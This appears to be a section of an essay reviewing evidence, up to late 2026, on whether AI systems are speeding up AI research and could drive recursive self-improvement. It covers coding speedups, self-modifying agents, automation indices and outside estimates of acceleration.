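*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, a similar test of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task. The agents have a fixed time to post-train small language models (continue their training after the main run), and a program then scores the results on question-answering tests. But people supply the partly trained models, so the agents do only the last part of the design. GPT-5.5 also kept stopping before its time ran out, and somebody had to tell it to continue.

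### Tasks with a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

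This is probably the closest published result to the direct test, because different designers get the same task. It is good evidence that newer models are much better at one kind of AI engineering. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. Anthropic also doesn't report how long each model worked or how much computing power it used.

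The result is also hard to express as a proportion. Mythos Preview's speedup was about 17 times as large as Opus 4's, but less than four times as large when measured in doublings of speed (5.7 against 1.6). To test the proportionality thesis, we would have to choose one of these scales and then determine how much more intelligent Mythos Preview is than Opus 4 on a comparable scale.

A more basic limitation is that faster code trains the same small model in less time without making it more intelligent, although a developer could use the time saved to train a larger one. Some gains of this kind also run out quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a kernel, a small program that runs the basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the greatest possible efficiency, no designer, however intelligent, can make it more than twice as efficient.

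In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves.

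If the two people each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result shows that AI agents can sometimes beat researchers at improving a training method, but it doesn't compare one generation of AI with the next. The improvement also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and a long chain of AI systems that each build a better one would need improvements that do.

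### Systems that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses artificial evolution to improve programs. A language model proposes changes, and an automatic test scores each new version. Novikov and colleagues, who built the system, reported that it sped up an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, which reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

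Gemini models had proposed the changes, so AI was helping to speed up the training of its successors. But a 1% saving is much smaller than the 10% steps in Chalmers's argument, and it is a saving in time rather than a gain in intelligence. The difference between 23% and 1% also shows that a large improvement in one component can improve the whole process only slightly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a chain in which each system builds the next. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests changes to its program instead of proving that they will help. It starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrites some of that software, and the new version attempts two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Versions that work go into an archive, and any of them can become the starting point for another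 change.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, reported that after 80 rounds the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot. They also ran the control that the direct test needs, in which the original agent made all the changes, and progress tapered off sooner. This suggests that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving programming agents, as we would expect from claim (c).

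The evidence is limited because the language model never changed. All the gains came from the software around it, and there is a limit to how much better tools can help a fixed model. Kirgis and colleagues add that some parts of the search process also stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows self-improvement in one part of an AI system, but it did not test whether an agent could design a better language model.

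Kirgis and colleagues had less success when they tried something similar. After some failed pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the software around their own research agents. It gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules in ways that didn't address the underlying problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine could try many changes and score each one automatically, but Fable 5 had no comparably quick way of checking whether an agent had become a better researcher. (Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this was not a test of the best that its models could do.)

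### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AL3 means AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

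To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Using the company's own models as judges is a weakness, because the ratings may reflect the company's optimism or miss human help that a task needed. But a rise from 1% to 26% seems too large to be explained by rating errors alone.

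OpenAI similarly claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of successful four- to eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention.

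The share of research that AI does doesn't determine how much faster the research goes. Suppose AI did 26% of a company's research instantly and gave no help with the rest. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did the same 26% but took as long as people do, research would not go any faster. If AI did the 26% instantly and also helped with the other 74%, research could go much more than 1.35 times as fast.

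AI's share of the work can also rise because the work changes. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as cleaning up old code. Adding many such jobs would raise AI's share even if the important research went no faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, notes that some people regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A high AI share doesn't by itself refute that view.

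Limited human attention already seems to be slowing Anthropic's agents. An internal study the company published in October found that by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. However, the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The Russian-language report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week. It also notes that the agents' hours measure computation and tool use, and don't show that the work was useful.

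### Research without a fixed goal

Most of these results come from tasks that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research when nobody can specify success in advance. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

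One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed from the expected data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, additional computing power for experiments, and several AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. In the tables project, the agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method worked. The reviewer called this a "proof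 by example" fallacy.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both left more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent used up its budget in just over two days, but again produced weak experiments and no new contribution.

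Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the core researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. I don't think this explains the result, because the faults were plain enough for AI reviewers to find too. But the experiment tested models from mid-2026, so it doesn't show how newer ones would do.

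Anthropic has some evidence that models are improving at this kind of judgment. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

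These figures overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly. On another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the human's choice only about 20% of the time. All the models faced the same decisions, so the gains from one model to the next still suggest that research judgment is improving along with other abilities. But choosing one next step is much easier than recognising after a day's work that a whole project needs to start again.

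How much this weakness matters depends on the kind of research the chain needs. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with developers making something larger, fixing what breaks and trying again. New ideas such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If so, AI could speed up progress considerably before it had good research taste. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. But a long chain would probably still need entirely new designs.

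### Whether AI has sped up AI progress

If AI systems are getting better at improving AI, progress should be speeding up by more than the growth in chips and staff can explain. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

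In November, METR published an outside estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and seeing unpublished results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and did not think that growth in computing power explained it. On a simple reading, the use of AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work might soon become more important.

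This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up the development of AI, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic could censor confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate also relies on the company's own index of benchmark results, which mostly covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement. The pace between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

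Estimates of this kind also depend on where the acceleration is assumed to begin. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes Anthropic's own scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index up to Mythos Preview. If the trend changes at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changes at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four. The larger increase comes from a single jump of about eight points in two months, which is weak evidence of a lasting change.

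Surveys of staff give higher numbers. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research employees in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, some employees in informal polls guessed that the figure was 12 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. People may also be reporting how much faster they finish particular tasks, and the whole project may not speed up by as much.

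AI could speed up research without making progress self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that if the supply of people and chips stopped growing, progress would keep accelerating only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If engineers now work four times as fast, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, they would have to be working more than nine times as fast.

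Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration over that period. They also think the feedback is getting stronger. Their 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent rate could be higher. For example, if the speedup had grown from twofold to fourfold over only the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above their threshold. No published data are good enough to rule this out.

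Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's data as showing flat performance on real research tasks. If he is right, some gains in general ability have not improved AI systems' ability to do AI research. But performance could still improve, and the amplification premise doesn't require progress to accelerate, so a failure to reach Cunningham's threshold wouldn't refute it either.

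### Which links have been observed

AI systems already help to build more capable successors, so part of the process can be observed. But people still direct the work, and all the evidence so far comes from systems that precede AI_1, the first system in Chalmers's chain.

| What the chain needs | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More capable models do better at the same design task | Clear on tasks that a computer can score, and much weaker on open-ended research |
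| An improved system is better at making further improvements | Seen in the Darwin Gödel Machine, with a fixed language model |
| A system builds one more intelligent than itself without people | Not observed |
| Design capacity rises at least in proportion to intelligence | Not measured |
| The gains continue for dozens of generations | Not observed |

The closest reported case of one model building another is on a smaller scale. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train Luna, a model smaller than Sol, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's main safety document for the release, doesn't mention this contribution.

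Companies could measure proportionality much sooner than they could build an autonomous chain. They already have the old models, chips and records needed for a small-scale version of the direct test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also proposes randomised trials of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. A company could, for instance, give successive models to similar teams for a few months and compare their progress. If the gains shrank from one model to the next even on small projects, that would be a good reason to doubt claim (c). If they didn't, we still wouldn't know whether the same relation holds for systems more intelligent than any human.
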